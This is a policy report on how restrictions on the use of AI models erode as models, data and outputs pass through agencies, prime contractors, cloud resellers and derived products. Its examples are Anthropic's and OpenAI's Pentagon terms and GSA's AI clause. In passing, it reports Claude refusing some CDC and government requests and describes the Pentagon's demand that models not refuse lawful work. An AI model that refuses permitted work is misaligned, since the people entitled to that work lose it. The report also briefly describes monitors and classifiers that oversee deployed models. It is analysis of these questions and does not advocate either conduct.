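# How AI use restrictions erode through interagency sharing, subcontractors and derived products

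## What a use restriction is and whom it binds

A use restriction is a rule about who may use a tool, model or dataset, or for what purpose. Companies that sell AI systems and public bodies that hold data often attach such rules to what they provide. For example, a developer may forbid its customers to use a model for mass surveillance, or a city may share its license-plate records with other police forces on the condition that nobody uses them to enforce immigration law. The party that first attaches a restriction is its originator.

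Originators seldom deal directly with everyone who uses their product. For example, a developer might license a model to a cloud company, which serves an integrator, a firm that builds another company's model into its own product. The integrator sells that product to a government agency, which runs it and sends some of the results to a second agency. These five parties form a chain, the sequence through which a tool, a dataset or an output passes. The developer may have a contract with only the cloud company.

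Most of this chain exists. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, announced that US defense and intelligence agencies would get Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, through Palantir's AI platform on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic later described Claude as part of military work on classified networks. Other Anthropic customers put Claude in products they sell to the government, or their engineers use it to make those products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Software that an engineer wrote with Claude may not contain Claude, but it is still a derived product, meaning anything made from restricted material, such as a summary, a score, an investigative lead or a retrained model. The second agency usually receives a derived product too.

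### Four ways of drawing the limit

A restriction by user limits who may have access to an AI system. OpenAI, for instance, said the Pentagon had agreed that the department's intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. A restriction by purpose prohibits using the system for a particular activity, whoever carries it out. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

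Restrictions by object apply to one dataset or one model. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and had fewer limits than its commercial terms. This difference affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial model it was using refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. Restrictions can also depend on place. OpenAI describes its Pentagon deal as cloud-only, with no models on devices in the field, where they could steer autonomous weapons.

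These limits have different weak points. A user limit fails when an authorized person runs a search for someone who has no access. A purpose limit depends on somebody knowing the purpose and judging it honestly, and the purpose can change after the data has moved. An object limit may not cover the next version of the model, or a copy trained on its answers. A location limit keeps the model in the supplier's cloud, but the model's answers leave as ordinary text.

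### Where the force comes from

The wording of a restriction determines its scope, but not whether anyone can enforce it. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* uses OpenAI's published terms as an example. Those terms mostly restate existing law, so they may forbid nothing new, but they could still give OpenAI a claim for breach of contract. Without them, OpenAI would have little basis for a claim, since a company generally cannot sue over other people's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

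Contracts are the most common source of a use restriction's force, but they reach the fewest people. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that contracts, unlike statutes, bind only the parties who signed them, a rule lawyers call privity. The developer in the chain above can sue the cloud company, but its restriction reaches the agency only if every contract in between repeats the duty in a flow-down clause. Anthropic's partners accepted its usage policy for defense work. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that policy as "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model.

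Even a party that holds a contract may not get a useful remedy from it in time. Tillipman notes that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep performing and seek money later. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with the AI laboratories were prototype agreements outside those rules. Such agreements contain only the dispute procedures the parties wrote into them.

A license, by contrast, is a rights holder's permission to copy or use a work, often on conditions, and it accompanies the work when it is passed on. It can therefore matter to people who never dealt with the originator, because they also need permission to copy or use the work. The rights holder enforces it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Milan court's ruling that a company that ignored the terms of an open-source license lost the license retroactively, so its sales became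 infringement.

But the license has to contain the limit, and many standard ones leave no room for it. Apache 2.0, a common open-source license, grants broad rights unconditionally, does not require users to accept anything and gives a complete list of the conditions for passing the work on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that a developer cannot fit use limits for later recipients into that structure. It also reports that 17.8% of models carry a custom license with use rules.

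A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they signed an agreement. For example, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency head exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. In this case, the government is restricting its own side's use of a supplier. The Pentagon invoked the act against Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions, and a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

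A statute also applies only as far as its text allows. A month earlier, the California court had ruled against the Pentagon under another law, which covers national security systems, partly because nothing in that law lets the Defense Secretary order every defense contractor to cut ties with a company. The legislature also chooses who enforces a statute. Under the 2018 act, the agency decides, and the supplier has 60 days to petition a specific appeals court. The people a statute protects can sue only if the law gives them that right.

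Technical controls apply to whoever sends the request, whether or not that person has agreed to them, and the party that built or runs the controls enforces them. Anthropic trains some limits into Claude itself, and the D.C. Circuit found that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Most of Anthropic's other safeguards did not carry over to Claude Gov. On the commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over the classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) on its own cloud.

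Tillipman argues that enforcement in practice depends more on the technical controls a vendor can maintain after deployment than on contract terms. That seems right at the moment of use but is less convincing afterward, because a classifier cannot control a summary that has already reached another agency.

### Erosion, breach and repeal

If the first agency in the chain promised not to use the model for mass surveillance and then did so, it committed a breach, because the restriction covers that use and binds the agency. Whoever the promise was made to has a claim.

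A rule is repealed when someone with the power to withdraw it does so. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and the following year Google reversed its ban on weapons and surveillance work, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts. Repeal can also be partial. In talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, then refused to give up the last two.

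A use restriction erodes when it remains in force but no longer covers the use it was meant to prevent. Suppose one agency has a model write a summary, and a second agency uses that summary to open deportation cases, which the developer's terms forbid. The second agency never agreed to those terms and used only the summary, not the model, so quite possibly nobody has violated them. Material leaves its originator's control in this way by three routes: agencies share it with one another, contractors pass it to other contractors, and people make derived products from it.

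Telling these apart requires reading the terms carefully. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the military's contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The Wall Street Journal then reported that US Central Command was using Claude to identify targets in Iran. That use appears to have been within the terms of both announcements, which allowed the military a phase-out of up to six months, although The Intercept presents it as use "despite" the ban.

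Jewitt and colleagues found a harder case in open-source software. An application builds in a language model whose license prohibits commercial use, but the application declares no license. A developer who sells a product based on that application gets no warning of the restriction. The rights holder has not given up any rights, so a court might well find infringement. In practice, though, the restriction no longer limits anyone downstream, and any breach would probably go unnoticed.

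The originator may be no better able to notice. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. A supplier that knows so little about how its product is used cannot tell whether a particular use breaches a restriction, results from the restriction's erosion, or is permitted.

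### Long chains and large pools

Two simple formulas show why length and size matter. Both are illustrations, and both assume that each party's conduct is independent of everyone else's.

If each of n handovers keeps the limit with probability p, the limit survives them all with probability p^n. When p is 0.9, it has a 59% chance of surviving five handovers, even though each party is fairly reliable.

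In a pool, n partners all hold the same data. If each leaks it with probability q, the chance that at least one leaks is 1−(1−q)^n. With 500 partners and a q of 1%, that chance is 99.3%. To lower it to 5%, q would have to be only about one in ten thousand.

*Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments assist US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and that this help can include data from Flock, a maker of license-plate cameras. If a city shared its records with 2,300 departments and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on against the city's wishes, there would be a 90% chance that at least one would. One in a thousand is surely far too low for a department that helps ICE as a matter of policy.

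Some handovers preserve a use limit more reliably than others, and an average hides the weak ones. Five handovers that preserve the limit 90% of the time on average may include four that always preserve it and one that does so half the time. The limit then survives all five half the time, rather than the 59% expected if each handover were 90% reliable. Someone who wants the data will also look for the weakest partner and, if refused, try the next.

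Links also fail together. Suppose all 500 partners use the same software with the same default setting, so that either all of them leak or none do. The chance of any leak falls from 99.3% to 1%, but any leak now involves all 500 partners. The expected number of leaking partners stays at five. In a series of five handovers, the same perfect dependence would raise the chance that a restriction survives from 59% to 90%.

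In one of the few studies to measure this, Jewitt and colleagues followed license labels along 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. In 87,639 of these chains, all three declared a license. Of those chains, 32.0% lost a license category (such as permissive or non-commercial) at the first handover and 13.6% at the second. Chains that had lost a category at the first handover had a 25% chance of a loss at the second, compared with 8% for the rest. The study covers only labels, which may differ from the legal position, and only models that disclose their training data, about 7% of those on the main public repository.

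The same data show that a single value of p can be badly misleading. Permissive licenses, which impose almost no obligations, survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category with real obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Licenses written for machine learning, the category that includes bans on uses such as surveillance, survived from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases and from model to application in 4.2%. For use restrictions, p at that last step is therefore far below 0.9.

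When restrictions erode in many places for the same reason, an originator can focus on that shared cause. A model trained on a dataset with no declared license often acquires a definite license anyway, and a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of such cases. Labeling those datasets would do more than pursuing thousands of applications. A shared cause can also work against originators. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, every Defense Department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a system for whatever the law permits. The memo weakened suppliers' limits across all those contracts, however careful each supplier had been with its own.

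## Contract terms passed through prime contractors, cloud providers and resellers

By early 2026 Claude was reaching the Pentagon by two contractual routes. In July 2025 the department's AI office had directly awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Tillipman notes that Claude also ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to propose targets. For Maven, Palantir dealt with the government, while Anthropic dealt with its commercial partners. A limit in one agreement did not automatically apply under the other.

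### Privity, beneficiaries and flow-down

Suppose a model reaches an agency through a cloud company and an integrator, and the agency uses it for surveillance that the developer forbids. Under privity, which limits contract claims to the contract's parties, the developer can sue only the cloud company, and only if the cloud company promised that its customers would respect the ban. The cloud company can then seek compensation from the integrator on the same condition, and the integrator from the agency. If one of those promises is missing, the claims can go no further, and a company that did nothing wrong itself may have to pay.

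An integrator may also be reluctant to bring these claims against an agency that is its customer, perhaps its largest. The developer's financial loss is hard to identify, since the agency paid for the surveillance queries like any others.

The main exception to privity is for third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders whom the signatories intended to benefit. For instance, an integrator and an agency could agree that the developer may enforce the surveillance ban directly. Without some sign of that intention, US courts generally treat an outsider who gains from a contract as an incidental beneficiary, with no right to sue. A developer three contracts away would usually be an incidental beneficiary, as would the people under surveillance.

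Developers therefore depend mostly on flow-down clauses, which require each company to obtain the same promise from the next. Each contract has its own copy of the restriction, which only the two parties to that contract can enforce, so the developer cannot enforce it against the agency. Negotiators can also weaken one copy without the developer seeing the change. A reseller can avoid some of these problems by having the agency accept the developer's own license, which creates a contract between the developer and the agency.

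In federal contracting, flow-down normally starts with the government. An agency imposes a duty on its prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract, and the prime contractor imposes it on subcontractors, who accept it because they want the sale. A developer's use limit has to be passed up this chain to the government, which has the most bargaining power.

The table sets out the position at each link of the chain, and between its two ends.

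| Parties | Whose terms govern | Who could see a violation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and cloud company | The developer's license, with any usage policy the cloud company accepted | The cloud company, if it may inspect requests | The developer can sue the cloud company or withdraw the model |
| Cloud company and integrator | The cloud company's terms, plus any developer limits they repeat | The cloud company, from account activity | The cloud company can suspend the account or sue |
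| Integrator and agency | The government contract | The integrator, in workflows it built or supports | The integrator can use the contract's dispute procedure |
| Developer and agency | None, unless the agency accepted the developer's license | The agency | None in contract |

The agency knows the most about how it uses the model but has the least reason to report a violation. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, some AI providers have no direct contract with the government and may be unaware that they are supporting a federal contract. Lists of contractors may not reveal the developer's involvement either. Fortune (2024) did not find OpenAI among the named contractors in a group of deals worth $4 million to $60 million each, but noted that partnerships with the listed firms could obscure its work. Microsoft and Palantir had already partnered in August 2024 to offer AI services centered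 on OpenAI's GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments.

### How the purchase route changes the terms

The way an agency buys AI determines whose terms it starts from. According to Washington Technology, agencies most often buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. Part 12 covers products that companies already sell commercially, and purchases under it start from the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy. An agency that wants broader rights has to ask for them and often has to pay more.

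That default favors use limits, but the vendor is whichever company sells to the agency. If that is a cloud company, the agency starts from the cloud company's terms, and the developer's policy applies only if those terms include it.

Agencies also acquire AI, such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, as an upgrade to software they already license. The existing agreement then governs the AI. An agency would have to reopen the whole deal to change its terms, so the commercial defaults usually remain.

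Many other purchases go through the Schedule, a set of master contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for use across the government. An agency that places an order inherits the master terms and has little power to change them. If those terms include the vendor's usage policy, the agency generally cannot override it. The arrangement also gives GSA a great deal of influence, because one change to a master contract affects every agency that orders under it.

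Under FAR Part 15, an agency can negotiate tailored terms on use, data and oversight. This route gives agencies the most freedom within the FAR, but it is slow and costly, and they tend to avoid it for fast-moving AI purchases.

Other transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and have no standard terms on use. Whether the supplier gets a firm restriction or the agency gets broad rights therefore depends on who needs the deal more.

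An integrator may resell a model under a commercial contract, a negotiated contract or an other transaction agreement, while the developer's terms are in a separate agreement that the agency has not signed. Tillipman warns that in this situation even a developer with its own government contract may not control how the military uses its model in the field. A use limit is therefore strongest at the outset when the agency buys directly from the developer on commercial terms.

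### Performing first and claiming later

A private supplier can often stop work when a customer seriously breaks a contract, but a federal contractor usually has to continue so that public work is not interrupted during the dispute. Unlike ordinary customers, the government can also end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work. In return, the Contract Disputes Act gives contractors a way to recover money. The contractor submits a claim to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, and can appeal the decision to a board or a court.

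This works badly for use limits, though it suits a dispute over the cost of a building, where money can put things right later. If an agency runs prohibited surveillance searches in January, a ruling two years later cannot undo them, and the supplier may have no financial loss to claim for. A developer that supplies the prime contractor is in an even weaker position, because the act covers companies that contract directly with the government. The developer generally has to persuade the prime contractor to bring the claim for it.

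The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements, as the Defense Department's guide confirms, so a supplier may lack even this process unless it negotiates its own. But the Act's absence could also leave the supplier free to negotiate a right to suspend service during a dispute, if the Pentagon wanted its product enough to agree.

A supplier can also try to end its contract. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the department broke the terms, but it has not disclosed the notice and dispute provisions that would apply. Termination withdraws the technology for every purpose, and only after the disputed use has taken place. The government might also prevent the supplier from leaving. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement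 was available.

Complaining publicly is cheaper, but it has become riskier since the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the court's broad reading of the supply-chain act could make contractors warier of publicizing disputes with the department.

### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's terms

In 2023 OpenAI still prohibited military use of its models. In March 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented in 2023 with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud version of the models. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that Azure OpenAI had become available to the US government in 2023 and said that Microsoft's terms of service applied to it. The spokesperson did not say when the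 Pentagon gained access, but said the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025.

Microsoft had taken this position two years earlier, according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024). The article describes slides from an October 2023 Defense Department training seminar, in which Microsoft proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create pictures for training battle management systems, which help commanders coordinate troops and strikes. Microsoft said that it had pitched the idea but had not begun the work, and that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used any OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. OpenAI said it had played no part in the pitch, had sold nothing to the Defense Department, and had no evidence that anyone had used its models in this way.

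If Microsoft is right about whose terms applied, the Pentagon probably did not break OpenAI's rule, although Gizmodo's headline implies that it did. OpenAI's policy bound OpenAI's customers, and the Pentagon was Microsoft's customer. Microsoft openly promoted military uses of its AI, so its own policy was unlikely to rule out the tests. Microsoft might have been in breach if it had promised OpenAI to impose the ban on its customers, but neither company addressed that in its statement. On the available evidence, the ban weakened when OpenAI's technology passed to Microsoft.

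Reports of the tests rely on unnamed sources, and the tests' purpose is unclear. OpenAI's statement that it had no evidence of battlefield use is not very reassuring, because Microsoft ran the service and presumably held the records. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use, which made the question moot for later work of this kind, although its bans on developing weapons and harming people remained.

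Fortune (2025), citing documents and data, reported that Israel's military was also buying OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with that military and that its policies prohibit customers from using its products to develop weapons. But if Israel's military had no agreement with OpenAI, it may never have accepted those policies.

### Claude on Palantir's platform

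Anthropic's policy extended further down the contract chain than OpenAI's because Anthropic's partners had accepted it for defense work. The dispute that followed was about whether Anthropic could ask how the military used Claude, and what the company might do with the answer.

*Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) traces the rift to early January, just after US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military got Claude through Palantir and Amazon, and it had appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. Soon afterward, Palantir and Anthropic held a regular check-in. A senior Defense Department official said that someone from Anthropic discussed the raid with a Palantir executive, who gathered that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon. Several people briefed on the matter said this exchange caused the rift.

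Anthropic called that account false. Its spokesman said the company had not discussed the raid with industry partners or expressed concerns to them, apart from routine conversations on "strictly technical matters".

The Pentagon's version is secondhand. An executive took a question or remark as disapproval, and a defense official later described the conversation to a journalist. The executive may have mistaken a technical question for an objection. Even by the Pentagon's account, though, Anthropic had to learn about a military operation through a routine meeting with a reseller, and raising the subject damaged its relationship with the customer.

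Albergotti writes that Palantir, as a matter of principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology, which made it an unlikely enforcer of Anthropic's policy. The policy's limits had worked with other, more careful contractors because they asked Anthropic first. In September 2025, firms working with federal law enforcement asked it to allow tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and it refused.

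Military planners feared they might come to rely on a company like Palantir, then discover during an operation that a supplier's rule prevented them from using its product. Officials told Albergotti that suppliers should have no say in how the Pentagon uses technology during operations. The fear is reasonable, because a commander cannot renegotiate a software license halfway through a raid and may not know which companies' terms apply to a Palantir product. Albergotti recalls that Elon Musk reportedly cut off Starlink, the satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian operation.

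The argument is less convincing when applied to Claude. Anthropic has no off switch for Claude Gov, so it could not have done what Musk reportedly did. It could have pressed its partners to withdraw access, or the model could have refused a request, which had happened before. A contract could address the risk of withdrawn access by forbidding the supplier to suspend service during an operation, while keeping the supplier's limits in force and leaving any dispute until afterwards. Refusals are harder to cover, because the drafters cannot predict all of them. Albergotti also thinks the stakes were lower than either side implied. He judges that Claude played no meaningful role in the raid, and reports that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of one of Palantir's custom applications.

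The Pentagon pressured Anthropic's customers. By mid-February officials were hinting that they might bar contractors such as Palantir from using Claude, and the formal exclusion followed. The government had statutory power over those companies, which were Anthropic's only route to the military.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

GSA tried to settle in advance whose terms would prevail by using a standard clause for AI purchases. Its terms matter to suppliers because it negotiates for so many buyers. In October 2026, for example, it expanded an agreement that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

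GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, was the first public version. It gave the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system, for the length of the contract, "for any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse a request because of the contractor's or a supplier's "discretionary policies", although no one would have to retrain a model to comply. The clause also overrode any conflicting terms, including those of companies that provided, operated or licensed the AI but had not signed the contract.

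This last provision conflicts with privity, because GSA and a contractor cannot agree between themselves to cancel a developer's rights against the contractor. The contractor would have had to allow the government every lawful use while still having to comply with the developer's usage policy. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI provider complied with the whole clause, even though the company gets the model under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate.

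The draft also departed from GSA's usual practice. Schedule contracts typically include the vendor's standard license terms, but the draft clause did not mention them, as the law firm Wiley observed in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

GSA's June draft narrowed the government's license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. They read the draft as keeping the ban on policy-based refusals, while Jenner & Block read it as dropping the ban. The draft also sorted suppliers into four roles (language model developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers), each with its own duties. The prime contractor had to pass the relevant duties to every company in a covered role or obtain the company's attestation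 that it had met the requirements.

Contractors replied that they did not have that much power over their suppliers. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, told GSA that most of its members' industry only integrates or uses other companies' models. Such firms cannot, for instance, stop a commercial provider from having people review content. PSC (2026), another association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer that has published such a model may have no dealings with the contractor.

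The clause is now in force, although GSA has not yet made it a permanent regulation. GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), presented the June text as a draft for comment before a formal rulemaking, a deviation or both, though lawyers often described it as a proposed rule. GSA chose a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations before formally amending them. Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* reports that GSA announced the final text on September 28 and that the clause took effect on October 19. It will remain GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

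The final version removed the four roles. The clause's duties now pass to subcontractors that handle government data and help design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. Nvidia had argued for a similar rule over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The prime contractor must use best efforts to vet these subcontractors and report material violations within 72 hours. The clause still prevails over conflicting commercial terms, including click-through agreements, as Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

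### Whether use limits could flow the same way

GSA designed its flow-down to protect the government's data from suppliers. The June draft, for example, barred suppliers from training models on the data, selling it, or transferring it to a company that had not accepted the same duties. In principle, a developer could use the same method for its own use limits. The integrator would promise to write the limits into its agency contract, report known violations within 72 hours and obtain a regular attestation from the agency.

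Bargaining power is the first obstacle. A subcontractor that rejects the government's data terms loses the sale, and a developer that insists on its use limits may lose it too, because the agency can often buy another model. By the end of February 2026, the Pentagon's own AI platform offered models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for unclassified work. A developer's best chance of keeping its limits is probably to offer a product that the agency cannot easily replace, or to agree on the same limits with several other developers, though such an agreement might raise antitrust questions.

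Under the precedence rule, if a developer's limit conflicts with GSA's clause, the clause prevails between the government and the contractor. Almost any limit on lawful use would have conflicted with the March draft. The June draft left more room for limits because it tied the license to the scope of work. An agency and a contractor could define that scope to exclude, say, immigration enforcement, and the developer's ban on that use would then be consistent with the contract. However, the developer may not be present when they define the scope.

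Even an agreed limit would be hard for the developer to check. The clause makes contractors report violations, and the evidence that a supplier has misused government data is often in the supplier's own systems. But when an agency misuses a model, the evidence is mostly in the agency's requests. The June draft required technical controls to stop suppliers' staff from viewing government data, and required that logs not record its content. The final text also defines "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Tillipman, who had proposed a similar test for what counts as protected government data, welcomed the definition as a clarification (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The government has good reasons to keep such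 records confidential, but a developer would need them to tell whether an agency was keeping to its limits.

An independent auditor with a security clearance could examine them and tell the developer only whether a violation had occurred. That would answer much of the confidentiality objection, though the agency would still have to agree to the audit.

A flow-down clause binds only the companies and agencies that take part in the purchase, not a second agency that receives a summary. Both drafts of GSA's clause gave the government full ownership of the model's outputs, which leaves a supplier little legal basis for controlling who receives them.

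## Limits defined by agency, by purpose and by "any lawful use"

A limit can fail even when every company and agency in the chain has accepted it, because its wording may not cover the use its author wanted to stop. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they wrote that opposition into very different terms in their dealings with the Pentagon in early 2026.

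### "Any lawful use"

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth required "any lawful use" language in the Defense Department's AI contracts and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks these constraints can reasonably include technical safeguards. If so, the department would not want a model that refuses lawful requests, whatever its contract allows.

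The department had already made this demand of Anthropic in fall 2025, when they were discussing deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department insisted that it, its contractors and its subcontractors be free to use Claude "for all lawful uses". This permission would have covered all of them from the start, without the flow-down clause that a supplier's limit needs to reach subcontractors.

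An "any lawful use" term prohibits only what the law already prohibits, so at most it gives the supplier a contract claim. The government also decides, at the time of use, what is lawful.

"Any lawful use" can permit different things as material moves from one agency to another. The military faces legal limits on domestic policing that an immigration agency does not. Suppose a military office has a model write a report on people crossing the border and sends it to ICE. The office generally could not make arrests based on that report, but ICE could. The "any lawful use" term would remain intact through this transfer and any number of others, because it places no limits on the recipient beyond those already in law.

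### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's terms named activities: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A use could therefore be lawful and still break the contract.

These words are imprecise too. They do not specify how many Americans an agency must watch before the surveillance is "mass". An agency that ran one search at a time, each with its own justification, could cover thousands of people without any single search looking like a violation. A weapon might not count as autonomous if an officer approves each strike, even if the officer has only a few seconds to do so. But in either case, the dispute would be over what the agency did, and a lawful purpose would be no defense.

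Exceptions also caused trouble. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered an exception that would require the department to call the company in real time for permission for a banned use. Michael later described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

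Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but Michael's objection has some merit. A commander can plan around a flat ban, whereas an exception that depends on a phone call involves a company's employees in an operation. Anthropic might have done better to write the exceptions down in advance, or to offer none.

The two sides may have been closer to agreement than their public quarrel suggested. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination against Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

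### OpenAI's terms, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) appeared on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI added language on March 2, after public criticism. OpenAI published only some of the agreement's clauses, and an unpublished one, such as a definition, could change what the others mean.

The February clauses allow "all lawful purposes" and then add restrictions that depend on other rules. The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing where no such requirement exists. The department writes its own policy, so it could narrow this restriction without amending the contract, unless the contract fixes the policy as of a certain date. The clause on domestic law enforcement likewise bars such work except where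 the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws permit it.

On surveillance, the February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". An agency could argue that monitoring under almost any internal rules is constrained, and that records sold by data brokers are not private. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, described the data-broker gap. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered".

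The March language is stronger. Nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", a prohibition described as "consistent with applicable laws", including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It also records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data the department buys.

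Tillipman argues that "consistent with applicable laws" could either reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She finds the second reading more likely, because the rest of the agreement also defines its limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. On that reading, OpenAI has no independent prohibition to enforce.

The sentence on purchased data is the best evidence against her reading. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every part of a contract some effect. If the ban covered only illegal surveillance, and the government may legally buy the data, the reference to purchased data would have almost no effect. The sentence also records the department's understanding, so the department would find it awkward to argue the opposite later.

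The "lawful use" limit left a gap for purchased data. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency, with its lawyers' approval, bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant. When someone asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyze commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this", which was wrong, at least in the government's view. A supplier that relies on the word "lawful" can easily overestimate how much the law forbids.

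"Intentionally" is the weakest word in the new clause. Intelligence agencies routinely pick up Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, which they call incidental collection and regard as legal. An analyst might have the model summarize a foreign target's correspondence and get a summary that names twenty Americans and describes what they wrote. The department could say it had kept its promise because the analyst did not set out to monitor them. Someone could later look up one of those Americans with an ordinary text search, which would not use OpenAI's system.

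Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". She suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or setting procedures for handling them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the same question about incidental collection in large datasets.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not count building dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither is neutral. His reading is still fair, because the text defines neither "surveillance" nor "monitoring". It is more convincing for the government's own records than for purchased ones, which the March language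 explicitly mentions.

The clause also protects a narrower group than it may seem to. In FISA, "U.S. persons" includes citizens and permanent residents but not, for instance, foreign students or people without legal status. If the contract uses the term the same way, the department could monitor those people, who are among the most likely to interest an immigration agency, without breaching the clause.

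OpenAI answers many of these worries by saying that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out, and that the contract makes this explicit. It also cites the safeguards it runs on its own cloud and the security-cleared staff who will assist the government. These safeguards might stop a use that the contract's wording doesn't forbid. But the contract also permits all lawful purposes, and Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safeguards blocked something lawful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

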